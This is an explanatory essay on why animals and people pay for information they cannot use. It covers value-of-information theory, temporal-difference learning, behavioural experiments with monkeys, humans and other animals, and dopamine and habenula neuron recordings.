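# Why monkeys and people pay for information they cannot use, and what this suggests about curiosity in trained AI

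## What non-instrumental information is and why paying for it is a puzzle

Non-instrumental information is information about an outcome that the receiver cannot use to change the outcome or to choose better. Suppose the organisers of a lottery drew the winning tickets this afternoon and will announce the result and hand out the $10 prizes at noon tomorrow. A ticket-holder can pay fifty cents to learn the result tonight, but cannot swap the ticket, sell it, buy another or collect the money any sooner. Plenty of people would still rather know tonight, and some would pay the fifty cents. Monkeys, rats, pigeons and starlings make the same kind of choice in the laboratory, sometimes giving up a lot of food or water to do so, and researchers have disagreed about the reason since the 1950s.

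Most of the information people look for is more useful than this. *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning* (Embrey, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of reading reviews to find a restaurant and checking a map for the fastest way home. The puzzling cases are those where nothing remains to decide, and clear everyday examples are rare. *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety* mentions a tense sports game, the outcome of a job interview and the result of a medical test, but a patient may well be able to do something about a test result. *On the value of information and other rewards* (Niv and Chan, 2011) gives the example that some people pay up to 40% more for a pregnancy test that works one day earlier. But a woman who knows a day earlier can also stop drinking a day earlier, so part of that premium may pay for useful information. Working out how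 much requires a way to price useful information.

### The instrumental value of information

The instrumental value of information is the gain in expected payoff from being able to act on it. Take the expected payoff of the best action once the signal has arrived, averaged over the signals that might arrive, and subtract the expected payoff of the best action without any signal:

V = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ E[u(a) | s] − maxₐ E[u(a)]

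Here s is a possible signal, P(s) is its probability, a is an available action and u(a) is the payoff of that action. E means the expected payoff, which is the average weighted by probability, and max means that the person picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, illustrates the idea with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk to the shops. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of rain is 40%, a dry walk without the umbrella is worth 10, a walk with it is worth 7 in any weather, and a soaking is worth 0. Without a forecast, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the walker takes it and gets 7. With a perfect forecast, the walker takes the umbrella only when it will rain, for an expected payoff of 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.8. The forecast is worth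 8.8 − 7 = 1.8, so the walker should pay up to that much for it.

A vaguer forecast might only ever move the chance of rain to 35% or 50%. Even at 35%, going without the umbrella yields 6.5, which is less than the 7 from taking it. The walker takes the umbrella whatever the forecast, so the forecast is worth nothing, even though the walker has learned something about the weather.

The lottery ticket is the extreme case. If half the tickets win, the holder's expected payoff without the early news is 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $0 = $5. It is still $5 with the news, because the holder can only wait until noon either way. The instrumental value of the news is therefore exactly zero, and anyone who pays fifty cents for it ends up fifty cents worse off.

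This is an instance of a general theorem, which Skyrms proves in *The Value of Knowledge*. An uninformed person has to pick the one action with the best average outcome, while an informed person can pick the best action for each signal. The informed person does at least as well on average, because they can always ignore the signal. They do strictly better unless the same action is best whatever the signal, or they were already sure what the signal would be. I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Skyrms found an earlier sketch in two manuscript pages by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s, and Pettigrew credits the first published version to Janina Hosiasson in 1931.

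The proof assumes that observing something does not change it. Skyrms's counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry but lights it to make sure it works, so it is already spent when it is needed.

Biologists have the same theorem, with offspring in place of money. In *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, Field and Bonsall (2017) start from the known result that free information never lowers an organism's expected reproductive success, then subtract c, the reproductive success lost by collecting the information. Information that would be worth zero if it were free is then worth −c. They suggest that this is one reason animals sleep, since an animal avoids that loss by not noticing things when nothing it could notice would change what it should do. On this reasoning, an animal that gives up food for information it can't use should leave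 fewer descendants than one that doesn't.

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, state two predictions of the standard theory: a chooser should be indifferent to non-instrumental information when it is free, and should refuse it when it costs anything. The second prediction is easier to test, because paying for the information is a mistake by the theory's standard, while taking it every time it is free is not, since an indifferent person may pick either option for any reason or none.

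### Why a standard learner should not care

All this assumes that the chooser knows the odds. A monkey has to learn them, and perhaps a preference for information develops as it learns. The usual account of such learning comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from reward which actions to take. Reward is what the agent gets at a given moment, such as a sip of water. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. A reward prediction error is the reward received or newly expected minus the reward expected before. It is positive when things turn out better than expected, negative when they turn out worse, and zero when they go as expected.

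Temporal-difference learning puts these errors to work. The agent does not wait for the final outcome to correct its estimates. When it moves from one situation to the next, it compares the two and shifts its estimate for the earlier one a little way toward the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the later one:

error = reward + value of the new situation − value of the old situation

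new estimate for the old situation = old estimate + (learning rate × error)

Suppose an agent chooses between two options. Both give a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, after the same delay. The informative option first shows an informative cue, a signal that reveals which outcome is coming. For example, a cross might appear before every reward of 1 and a wave before every reward of 0. The uninformative option also shows a cross or a wave first, in another colour, but the shape is unrelated to the outcome. After long experience, the agent values the informative cross at 1, the informative wave at 0, and each uninformative shape at 0.5.

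The agent also learns a value for the informative option itself. Suppose its estimate is 0.5 and its learning rate is 0.1. If it chooses the option and sees the cross, the error is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and the estimate rises to 0.55. If it sees the wave next time, the error is 0 − 0.55 = −0.55, and the estimate falls to 0.495. Over many trials these changes cancel out, and the estimate stays near 0.5. The uninformative option also comes out at 0.5, so the two options differ only in when the errors occur.

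| What happens | Learned value of the cue | Error at the cue | Error at the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative cross, then 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Informative wave, then 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Meaningless shape, then 1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Meaningless shape, then 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The informative cues make the good and bad surprises come a few seconds earlier but don't add to their sum. Discounting, which means valuing later rewards less, doesn't favor the informative option either, because the rewards arrive at the same time under both options and shrink by the same factor. If choosing the informative option reduces the reward by 0.1 on every trial, its value settles at 0.4 and the agent learns to avoid it. Niv and Chan do the same arithmetic with the amounts from a monkey experiment, 0.88 ml or 0.04 ml of water. The animal should expect the average, 0.46 ml, and the cue then raises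 or lowers that expectation by 0.42 ml.

Beierholm and Dayan (2010), in *Pavlovian-Instrumental Interaction in ‘Observing Behavior’*, also conclude that a standard temporal-difference learner should not develop a strong and enduring preference. A learner that starts with poor estimates can favor one option for a while, but only until the estimates settle. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, report that models using TD(λ), a popular variant, are not even indifferent but actively avoid advance information.

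At least one animal seems to behave like the standard learner. In *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) offered eight goldfish two options of this kind, more than 500 times each. The fish learned to tell the cues apart but showed no preference between the options. The sample is small, but the result makes it less likely that every learner would behave as the other species do.

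### Pigeons, pedals and the dating of lotteries

Psychologists first studied the subject in pigeons. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments that L. B. Wyckoff published in 1952, in which a pigeon pecked at a white key. During rich periods pecking brought food every 30 seconds, and during poor periods it brought none. The periods alternated unpredictably, and the pigeon could not change them. If it stood on a pedal, however, the key turned red in a rich period and green in a poor one. The pigeons readily used the pedal. Wyckoff called this an observing response, meaning an action whose only effect is to produce an informative cue.

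By the strict definition, the information in Wyckoff's set-up had slight instrumental value, because a pigeon that saw green could stop pecking and save effort. Later experimenters removed this value by delivering or withholding the reward regardless of what the animal did after choosing.

Economists came to non-instrumental information separately, by asking whether people care when they learn an outcome. In *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, Kreps and Porteus (1978) described a chooser who distinguishes between lotteries by when their uncertainty resolves, and showed that no single utility function over payoffs can represent such choices. Ordinary expected utility is the special case in which the timing makes no difference. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (2023) measures the strength of a chooser's taste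 for non-instrumental information by comparing how sharply a curve describing their attitude to risk bends at two points. Under ordinary expected utility, the measured taste is zero because the curve is a straight line.

Early news about income can also help people plan. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation*, distinguish this planning value from a pure "psychic preference" for early or late news. For example, someone who hears today about next year's bonus can put off taking out a loan. The lottery at the start of this section has a $10 prize and a one-night wait to rule out this planning value. If the prize were a million dollars, the winner could use the evening to start planning.

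### What an experiment has to rule out

A preference for information counts as non-instrumental only if the subject gets nothing else by choosing the informative option. The most obvious concern is that choosing it might also bring extra reward, either by changing the odds or by keeping an animal on task so that it completes more trials and drinks more. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka made the large and the small drink equally likely whichever option their monkeys chose, and checked that the monkeys failed fewer than 2% of trials with either option.

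The subject might also use the information to get more out of the same reward. A monkey that knows a big drink is coming could tense its cheeks and swish the water around more pleasantly. The psychologist C. C. Perkins raised this kind of objection in 1955. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka answered it with a second task that added another cue, which was always informative and appeared on every trial 1.5 seconds before the water. Their monkeys could therefore prepare equally well under both options and were choosing only between knowing at once and knowing a little later. They chose this interval because an animal may not have time to respond to a cue less than about 0.75 seconds before the water, and starts to misjudge when the water will arrive if the cue comes more than about two seconds before it.

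A different problem with human participants is that they may not believe the experimenter. A participant who half suspects that looking improves the odds is paying for better odds. Bennett and colleagues told their participants that every outcome was fixed before they chose and that their choice did not affect their chances of winning. They also took the fee only from winnings, so that nobody could lose money by looking and a dislike of losses could not affect the choice. Such instructions reduce the problem, though an experimenter can't be certain that everyone understood them. Animals can't be given instructions, so experimenters rely on long training instead.

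Finally, the subject may like the look of one option. A monkey may prefer orange to green, or be attracted to an option that shows a new or more varied picture. Experimenters can control for this by making the cues as alike as possible and rotating them. In the human experiment, both options revealed a row of five red and black cards. Ajuwon and colleagues used four sounds with their rats and varied which sound meant what from rat to rat. A stricter check is to swap the meanings of two colours halfway through and see whether the animal's choices follow the information or stay with the colour.

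### The explanations on offer

If a subject still pays after all these precautions, some part of the account above must be wrong, and researchers disagree about which. One view relies on conditioned reinforcement, in which a cue becomes rewarding because it has been paired with a primary reward such as food. On this view, the good-news cue attracts the animal more than the bad-news cue puts it off, so the two no longer cancel. Another view counts anticipatory utility, the pleasure or dread felt while waiting, as part of what an outcome is worth, so a winner who knows early has a pleasant evening as well as $10. Beierholm and Dayan suggest that an animal's attention lapses more often when it is waiting for an uncertain reward than for a sure one, which leads it to undervalue the uninformative option. Some biologists think the animals are following a foraging rule that works in the wild, where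 they can leave after a bad sign, but fails in the laboratory, where they have to wait. The remaining view is that information is itself rewarding, because real learners have limited memory, time and knowledge of the world, and those that wanted to know things for no immediate reason did better in the long run.

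## What monkeys and people give up to know in advance

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka tested two rhesus macaques, V and Z. In their first task, two coloured targets appeared on a screen, one on each side, and the monkey chose one by looking at it. A few seconds later it got a big or a small drink of water. One colour led to a cue whose shape showed which drink was coming, and the other led to a cue with a random shape. The targets changed sides at random so that a habit of looking left would not be mistaken for a preference for information. On some trials only one target appeared, which kept the monkeys familiar with both options.

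After a few days of training, monkey Z chose the informative colour on about 80% of trials and monkey V on nearly all of them. Each made more than 150 free choices in an average session, so luck can't explain the preference. Still, two animals are limited evidence about monkeys in general.

In the second task, an extra cue before every drink gave the monkeys time to get ready whichever option they chose. Both still preferred to know at once, about as strongly as in the first task. At first they chose the informative colour less than half the time, because the experimenters had reused two colours from a pilot experiment where their meanings were reversed. The monkeys came to prefer the informative colour, and when the experimenters swapped the meanings again, both switched to the newly informative one. They wouldn't have switched if they simply liked one colour. But they lost no water by choosing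 to know early, so by the standard theory it was not a mistake.

### Paying in water, money and pain

In 2015 Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Ethan Bromberg-Martin published an experiment in the journal *Neuron* in which monkeys gave up water for information. The macaques chose between gambles on a screen, where coloured columns showed how much water they could win. With one gamble they learned immediately whether they had won, and with the other they had to wait to find out. The water arrived at the same time either way. According to the University of Rochester, where Blanchard and Hayden worked, the monkeys picked the gamble with the immediate result even when it offered up to 25% less water. That figure is an upper limit, so they presumably gave up less than that in a typical choice.

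The monkeys were also keener to know the outcome in advance when they could win more water. We can't tell why from this result, because a bigger prize in a win-or-lose gamble raises both the average payoff and the gap between winning and losing.

People also pay to know in advance, at least in small amounts. Bennett and colleagues gave 40 people a series of lotteries that paid 20 cents or nothing, with equal odds. Each result came after an 18-second wait, during which five cards turned over one at a time. In the informative set of cards, mostly black meant a win and mostly red meant a loss. In the other set, the colours were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, depending on the trial. The fee came only out of wins, so a 5-cent fee lowered the expected payoff from 10 cents to 7.5.

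Participants chose the informative cards on 44% of trials. They chose them more than half the time when the cards were free, less often at each higher price, and sometimes even at 5 cents. Over the whole session, they gave up 2.87% of the money they could have won. This was about a quarter of what they would have given up by buying the information every time, which was about 11% because the average price was 2.25 cents on a win of 20 cents. In a second experiment, 40 other people gave up 2.75%.

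Some of those purchases could have been mistakes, since people sometimes press the wrong key. To check this, Bennett and colleagues fitted two models to the choices. In one, people cared only about money but chose with some randomness. This model predicted that every participant would choose information less often than they did. The other model added a personal dislike of waiting in uncertainty, and it fitted 37 of the 40 participants better. It also did better overall when the researchers excluded trials where information was free. People did not buy noticeably less as the session went on, as they might have if they had been confused at first or had bought information for its novelty.

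Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) thought that willingness to pay a few cents might not prove much, so in *When knowledge hurts* they had participants accept pain in exchange for information. A device heated the participant's forearm for about two seconds, to a temperature the participant had earlier rated as low, moderate or high pain (on average 38.3, 42.0 and 45.8°C).

Each trial was a coin flip between two amounts of points, for example 30 and 70. The participant saw both amounts but did not know which went with the red side of the coin and which with the blue. Participants who accepted the heat found out before the flip. Those who refused it waited just as long and saw the coin land on red or blue, but did not learn how much they had won. The points went into their total either way. Participants therefore accepted the heat to learn a result they would not otherwise have learned, whereas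 those in the card experiment gave something up to learn theirs sooner.

Forty people made 96 of these choices each. They accepted pain less often as it got stronger, but they still accepted the high pain on nearly half the trials. The researchers had told them they could win up to 10 Australian dollars in the session, so an average flip was worth about ten cents at most.

People who volunteer for a pain experiment may feel that they ought to accept some pain, which could explain part of this but can't easily explain all of it. Participants accepted the heat more often when the two amounts were further apart and when their average was higher, whereas someone who only wanted to be cooperative would have no reason to consider the amounts.

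### One task for people and monkeys

These figures are hard to compare because the 25% is an upper limit for monkeys playing for water, while the 2.87% is an average for people who faced four fixed prices, one of them zero. In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (2024), Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues designed a task for both species and tested 565 people and four monkeys.

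On each trial the person or monkey chose between two offers. Each offer showed four possible rewards and gave one of them at random. People saw four stacks of one-cent coins, and monkeys saw four bars whose heights stood for amounts of juice. The colour of the offer (or its texture, for monkeys) showed whether an informative cue would follow. The researchers randomly assigned the colours for each person and swapped them halfway through the session. As in the second task of 2009, the monkeys always saw the outcome shortly before the juice arrived.

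The offers differed in average reward as well as in information, so the researchers could calculate from the choices how much reward people and monkeys would give up for information. They took the trials with one informative and one uninformative offer and plotted how often people chose the informative one against the difference in average reward. People chose each offer half the time when the informative one paid 1.00 cent less on average. If they had placed no value on information, this would have happened when both paid the same, so the information was worth 1.00 cent to them, or 17% of the average expected reward in the task. The same calculation for one of the monkeys, R, gives 0.048 ml of juice, or 16%.

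The two numbers are probably close by coincidence, since one is an average over hundreds of people and the other comes from a single animal. It is also unclear whether the human figure would hold for larger sums. The average offer was worth about 6 cents, and none of these experiments shows that anyone would give up $17 to learn early about a $100 prize.

### Why some information costs more

People and all four monkeys gave up more for information about an outcome when it was more uncertain. People gave up an average of 1.06 cents when the outcome was uncertain and 0.72 cents when it was certain. (Why people gave up anything for information about a certain outcome is discussed below.)

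To see what drove the price, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues fitted a formula to the choices of each person and monkey. In simplified form it is:

value of an offer = a·E + b·U + I·(c + d·E + e·U)

E is the expected reward and U is the uncertainty about the reward. I is 1 if the offer comes with information and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers estimated the weights a to e from the choices. The part in brackets is what information adds to the offer. It consists of a flat amount c and two amounts that grow or shrink, one with the expected reward and the other with the uncertainty.

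The weight e was positive in all four monkeys and in the human group as a whole, so information added more value when there was more uncertainty for it to remove. The weight d was clearly positive in two monkeys, clearly negative in one and close to zero in the other. Yet when valuing the offers themselves, all the monkeys and nearly all the people cared much more about expected reward than about uncertainty. So the monkeys were not simply adding a bonus for information to whatever they already liked, because that bonus should have followed expected reward more closely than uncertainty.

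The formula also separates the desire for information from the taste for gambling. The weight b is positive for a chooser who likes risky offers and negative for one who avoids them. The monkeys mostly liked risk and the people mostly avoided it, but both gave up more reward for information when the outcome was uncertain. One monkey, P, sought risk in some sessions and avoided it in others, but its e stayed positive throughout. These results are hard to explain with theories in which the same mechanism produces attitudes to risk and to information.

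The evidence on expected reward is more mixed in people. In the pain experiment by Bode and colleagues, both a higher average reward and a wider gap between the amounts made people more willing to accept the heat, though the gap had the larger effect. Kobayashi, Ravaioli and colleagues (2019) separated the two motives in another way, in a study of 257 people. The reward on each trial was the total of separate lottery prizes, and participants could ask about one of the lotteries. To minimize their uncertainty about the total, they should have asked about the lottery with the more uncertain prize, whatever its average. Some people's requests depended on uncertainty, but other people's depended on expected value.

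### Which kind of uncertainty

"More uncertain" can mean several things. The standard deviation measures how far outcomes typically lie from their average. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest outcomes. Shannon entropy depends only on the probabilities, and in simple cases it is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the outcome.

In most experiments these measures rise and fall together. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues separated them with two kinds of offer. A 50/50 offer gave a big or a small reward with equal probability. A 25/50/25 offer gave the same big and small rewards a quarter of the time each, and a medium reward half the time. If the rewards were, for example, 2, 6 and 10 coins, both kinds of offer would average 6 coins.

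Both uncertain offers have a range of 10 − 2 = 8 coins. In the 50/50 offer, each outcome is 4 coins from the average, so the standard deviation is 4. In the 25/50/25 offer, the outcome is 4 coins from the average half the time and equal to the average otherwise, so the standard deviation is √(0.5 × 4² + 0.5 × 0²) = √8, or about 2.83.

Entropy ranks the two offers in the opposite order. The 50/50 offer has an entropy of 1 bit because one yes-or-no question ("Is it the big one?") is enough to identify the reward. For the 25/50/25 offer, the best first question is whether the reward is the middle one. Half the time the answer is yes, and half the time a second question is needed, so the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

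| Offer | The four possible rewards | Standard deviation | Range | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 25/50/25 | 2, 6, 6, 10 | 2.83 | 8 | 1.5 bits |
| 50/50 | 2, 2, 10, 10 | 4 | 8 | 1 bit |

People and monkeys valued information most for the 50/50 offer, as the standard deviation predicts. Entropy would predict the highest value for the 25/50/25 offer, and range would predict equal values for both uncertain offers. The pattern held for every monkey, and for people whether they liked risk, avoided it or had no clear attitude to it. A model based on the standard deviation also fitted the choices better than models that used range, entropy or no measure of uncertainty.

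The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, ranks the offers in the same order as the standard deviation (16 against 8), and so does the average distance from the mean (4 against 2), so the result doesn't show which of these measures best explains the choices. It does count against the idea that people and monkeys in this task valued information by the number of bits it contained. They gave up more juice or money to learn the outcome of the offer whose possible amounts varied more, even though learning it provided fewer bits.

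### How early the news comes

Three of the monkeys also did a version of the task in which each offer included a picture of a clock. The clock showed how long the monkey would wait for the cue, how long after that the outcome would be revealed, and how long until the end of the trial. All three valued information most when the cue came early and the outcome came late, which gave them the most advance notice.

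Monkeys prefer their juice sooner, but a general liking for getting things early doesn't explain this, because the timing of the cue made a difference even when the timing of the juice did not change. Among offers that delivered juice after 7.3 to 7.8 seconds, monkey R preferred information more strongly when the cue came earlier. In the two monkeys whose neurons the researchers also recorded, the advantage of an early cue was greater when the outcome was more uncertain.

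A separate group of 210 people chose between seeing an informative cue early and seeing it late. On average they valued the early cue more, but the preference was statistically clear in only 21% of individuals. In the second experiment by Bennett and colleagues, the cards turned over every one, three or five seconds, and people bought the information less often when the cards turned more slowly. Speed affected their choices much less than price did.

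Mice were also more likely to choose information the longer they had to wait for a drink, according to Columbia University's report on a 2026 study by Jennifer Bussell and colleagues. These results fit an aversion to uncertainty and a pleasure in anticipation about equally well, because a longer wait leaves more time both to be unsure and to look forward to a reward that is definitely coming.

### People who do not pay, and people who pay for nothing

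People differ widely in how much they want information. In the 2024 experiment, they chose the informative offer 69% of the time overall, and the preference was statistically clear in also 69% of participants. A few of the others seemed to prefer not to have the information, but even they generally minded it less when it would remove more uncertainty.

The link between people's uncertainty and how much they give up for information is also weaker in individuals than the group result suggests. The weight e was positive in only 60% of participants, clearly positive in 12% and clearly negative in 2%. Individual estimates are noisy, so many of the others may have had a small but real effect. The monkeys' weights were all higher than the human average. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest this is because the monkeys had much more training and were working for something to drink.

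Anxiety may explain some of the differences. Bode and colleagues found that participants who scored as more anxious on questionnaires accepted low pain for information more often, with correlations of about 0.35. They found no such link at moderate or high pain and treated the analysis as exploratory, so the evidence is weak.

The 0.72 cents that people paid when the outcome was certain is harder to explain. If all four stacks of coins are the same height, the cue can't reveal anything, so a person who pays only to resolve uncertainty should pay nothing.

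Bromberg-Martin and colleagues offer two possible reasons why people paid for information about outcomes that were already certain. People may have liked seeing an extra picture, or they may have wanted confirmation that the money would reach their account. The monkeys needed confirmation less because they got juice on every trial, while the people got their money in a lump sum at the end. Some people may also have chosen the informative colour because they mistakenly thought it paid more coins. But in a questionnaire after the experiment, many participants correctly reported that the colour stood for information and not for extra coins, and this group also paid for information when the outcome was certain.

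If people also paid a flat 0.72 cents for the picture or the confirmation when the outcome was uncertain, they paid only the remaining 0.34 cents to resolve the uncertainty. That would be about 6% of the average expected reward, not 17%. The 6% figure may be too low, since a person who is about to learn something from the cue may not care about it as a picture or a confirmation. Still, 17% is best treated as the price of everything the cue provided, not just of resolving uncertainty.

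This objection applies less to other experiments. In the card experiment, people saw five cards and then the result of the lottery whichever set they chose, so they could not have been paying for extra pictures or for confirmation. The 210 people who chose between an early and a late cue got a cue either way. In the second task that Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka gave their monkeys in 2009, both options also ended with an informative cue. Subjects still preferred early information in all three experiments, but people paid only small amounts for it in the card experiment, and the other two did not measure how much water or money subjects would give up for it.

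### Wanting to know what might have been

People also look for information about outcomes that can no longer happen. Someone who has just bought a house may keep checking the prices of other houses in the area. Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, studied this with data from 38 people playing a balloon game. On each trial, the player chose a number of pumps from 0 to 12. Each pump earned points, but if the balloon went past a hidden limit, it burst and earned nothing. After seeing whether the balloon had survived, the player could ask to see its limit, but asking added a wait of up to six seconds at the end of the trial.

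Players asked to see the limit on 52% of the trials they won and 40% of those they lost. They asked more often when each pump had been worth more points and less often when the wait was longer. After a win, the answer was nearly always unwelcome because it showed they could have pumped further. Lau and colleagues cite *Counterfactual curiosity in real decisions* (Bogani and colleagues, 2025) as another study in which people were more curious when the alternative was likely to be better than what they got.

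Players felt slightly worse after looking than after not looking, by about 0.9 points on a 20-point scale. This comparison could be misleading, because players chose when to look and may have looked on trials that bothered them more. A more convincing sign that looking made them feel worse is that players felt worse the more points they had missed, but only if they looked.

Uncertainty did not affect curiosity here as it did in the coin and juice task. The number of pumps had no clear effect on whether winners asked to see the limit. A player who wins after two pumps should be more curious than one who wins after ten, because the first knows very little about the limit and the second knows it must be close. Lau and colleagues suggest that players were checking whether their choice had been reasonable.

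That possibility raises a doubt about whether the information was useless. The limit varied at random, so the limit on one trial did not predict the next, but players who did not know how high the limits usually were could learn this by looking at enough of them. Seeing that a balloon could have taken five more pumps led players to add about half a pump on the next trial. Lau and colleagues treat this as an effect of useless information. It could also be what a sensible player does while learning the game, particularly since these players were somewhat cautious, averaging 5.1 pumps against an average limit of 6.1.

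## How dopamine and habenula neurons respond to informative cues

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. Many of these neurons lie in two neighbouring regions of the midbrain, the substantia nigra pars compacta and the ventral tegmental area. They fire a burst when an animal gets more reward than it expected, or sees a cue that promises more. Their firing hardly changes when things go as expected, and they briefly fall quiet when things go worse than expected. A reward prediction error behaves the same way in temporal-difference learning. Many researchers think the dopamine adjusts the connections between other neurons, so that the animal repeats whatever led to a burst.

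The lateral habenula, a small structure near the middle of the brain, shows the opposite pattern. Its neurons fire more when a cue rules out a reward and less when a cue promises one. The patterns are opposite because the habenula inhibits the dopamine neurons, mainly through a relay called the rostromedial tegmental nucleus, as *Diverse sources of reward value signals in the basal ganglia nuclei* explains. A cue that promises a reward reduces this inhibition, which lets the dopamine neurons fire more.

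The habenula isn't the only source of the dopamine signal. When Tian and Uchida damaged the habenula in mice, dopamine neurons lost only some parts of their error signal (*Habenula lesions reveal that multiple mechanisms underlie dopamine prediction errors*, 2015). The habenula's bursts are brief, but Lee and Hikosaka found that another region, the periaqueductal gray, keeps up a steadier signal of the reward still to come (*Lateral habenula and periaqueductal gray neurons signal reward prediction error*, 2026). The balance between these two signals affects whether an animal keeps trying after a setback.

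A standard learner values informative and uninformative options equally. If dopamine neurons follow the standard theory, they should respond the same way to both.

### One trial, from target to water

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka tested this by recording single neurons in monkeys V and Z during the first of their two tasks. An electrode can't show which chemical a neuron releases, so they looked for the usual signs of a dopamine neuron: slow, irregular firing and broad electrical spikes. Of 108 neurons, 84 had these signs. They analysed the 47 that had at least 60 trials of data and clearly distinguished big drinks from small ones, 20 from monkey V and 27 from monkey Z.

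They kept only neurons that responded to water, so their results can't show what share of all dopamine neurons respond to information. But they chose the neurons without regard to their responses to the coloured targets, so the selection could not have produced the result that follows.

Each trial began with a spot of light, and 0.8 seconds later one or two coloured targets appeared. If only the informative target appeared, a typical neuron fired a burst, even though the target did not indicate how much water the monkey would get. If only the uninformative target appeared, the neuron fired less than usual. If both appeared, it responded much as it did to the informative target alone. The monkey then looked at a target, saw a cue for 2.25 seconds and got its water.

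| | Informative trial | Uninformative trial |
|---|---|---|
| Target appears | More firing | Less firing |
| Cue appears | More firing if it means a big drink, less if it means a small one | Little change |
| Water arrives | Little change | More firing for a big drink, less for a small one |

The standard theory predicts the neurons' responses to the cue and the water, but not their responses to the targets. For monkey V, both targets were followed by 0.46 ml of water on average, so according to the theory neither should have changed the firing.

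The neurons' responses to the targets make sense if the neurons also signal an information prediction error, the difference between the information a monkey receives or now expects and the information it expected before. The experimenters showed the informative target alone, the uninformative target alone and both together equally often, so a monkey that always chose information when it had a choice would get it on two trials out of three. The informative target raised the chance of information from 2/3 to 1, an error of +1/3, and the uninformative target lowered it from 2/3 to 0, an error of −2/3.

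The effect was modest in a single neuron on a single trial. For a random pair of trials, one showing only the informative target and the other only the uninformative target, the average neuron fired more for the informative target about 61% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The difference is easy to see only across many trials or neurons.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also checked whether the neurons' responses varied with how strongly the monkeys preferred information. Monkey V had the stronger preference, and its neurons distinguished the two targets more sharply. Monkey Z's preference varied from day to day, and its neurons distinguished the targets more sharply on days when it was stronger (rank correlation 0.44). They couldn't make this day-by-day comparison for monkey V because it chose information nearly every time. The monkeys' preference for information showed no clear relationship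 with the neurons' responses to water, which makes it less likely that the neurons were simply more responsive on some days.

Still, this correlation comes from 27 neurons in one monkey and doesn't establish causation. The bursts may teach the monkey to choose information, as Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggest, or some other factor may strengthen both the monkey's preference for information and the neurons' response on the same days.

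*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports that dopamine release in rats followed their errors as they learned to predict neutral cues, before those cues had anything to do with reward. Dopamine can therefore respond to a surprise that has no value, so a dopamine response to a cue doesn't by itself show that the cue is rewarding. But surprise at the shapes doesn't explain the monkey result. The uninformative cue in that task was just as hard to predict as the informative one, since either could be a cross or a wave, and the neurons hardly responded to it.

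### When the information itself is uncertain

In 2011 Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka published a second study, this time recording from the habenula. In the design, as Niv and Chan describe it, the monkeys chose between two of three options. The "sure" option always led to an informative cue, the "never" option always led to a meaningless one, and the "maybe" option led to either with equal probability. Whatever the monkey chose, it was equally likely to get 0.88 ml or 0.04 ml of the drink. The monkeys nearly always picked the option more likely to bring information.

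Some of the habenula neurons that fired less for cues that predicted more water also fired less for cues that predicted more information. Comparing the sizes of the two responses gives the value of the information in water. Getting the information about two seconds early was worth as much as 0.17 ml, more than a third of the average drink.

The maybe option allows a stricter test, because a monkey that picks it does not know whether it will get information. Suppose the information is worth 0.17 ml of water. The sure option is then worth 0.46 + 0.17 = 0.63 ml, the never option 0.46 ml, and the maybe option 0.545 ml, halfway between them. The cue for the big drink signals 0.88 ml of water and provides information worth 0.17 ml, for a total of 1.05 ml. After the maybe option, the prediction error is 1.05 − 0.545 = +0.505 ml. After the sure option, it is only 1.05 − 0.63 = +0.42 ml, because the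 monkey already expected the information.

The middle column of the table gives the errors calculated this way. The habenula neurons fitted the pattern with the sign reversed. After the maybe option, the big-drink cue reduced their firing more than it did after the sure option, and the small-drink cue increased it less. A meaningless cue made them fire only after the maybe option, when the monkey might have hoped for something better.

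| What the monkey sees | Error if information is worth 0.17 ml | Error if the big-drink cue is overvalued by 0.34 ml |
|---|---|---|
| Sure, then big-drink cue | +0.42 | +0.59 |
| Maybe, then big-drink cue | +0.505 | +0.675 |
| Sure, then small-drink cue | −0.42 | −0.59 |
| Maybe, then small-drink cue | −0.335 | −0.505 |
| Maybe, then meaningless cue | −0.085 | −0.085 |
| Never, then meaningless cue | 0 | 0 |

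The same pattern can arise even if the monkeys place no value on information itself. In the right-hand column, the monkey instead overvalues the big-drink cue by 0.34 ml. It sees that cue on half of the sure trials, so the sure option is again worth 0.46 + 0.17 = 0.63 ml. The gap between a cue's effect after "maybe" and its effect after "sure" is 0.085 ml in both columns. Only the absolute sizes of some errors differ, and to tell the two explanations apart by those sizes, we'd have to know exactly how firing rate translates into value.

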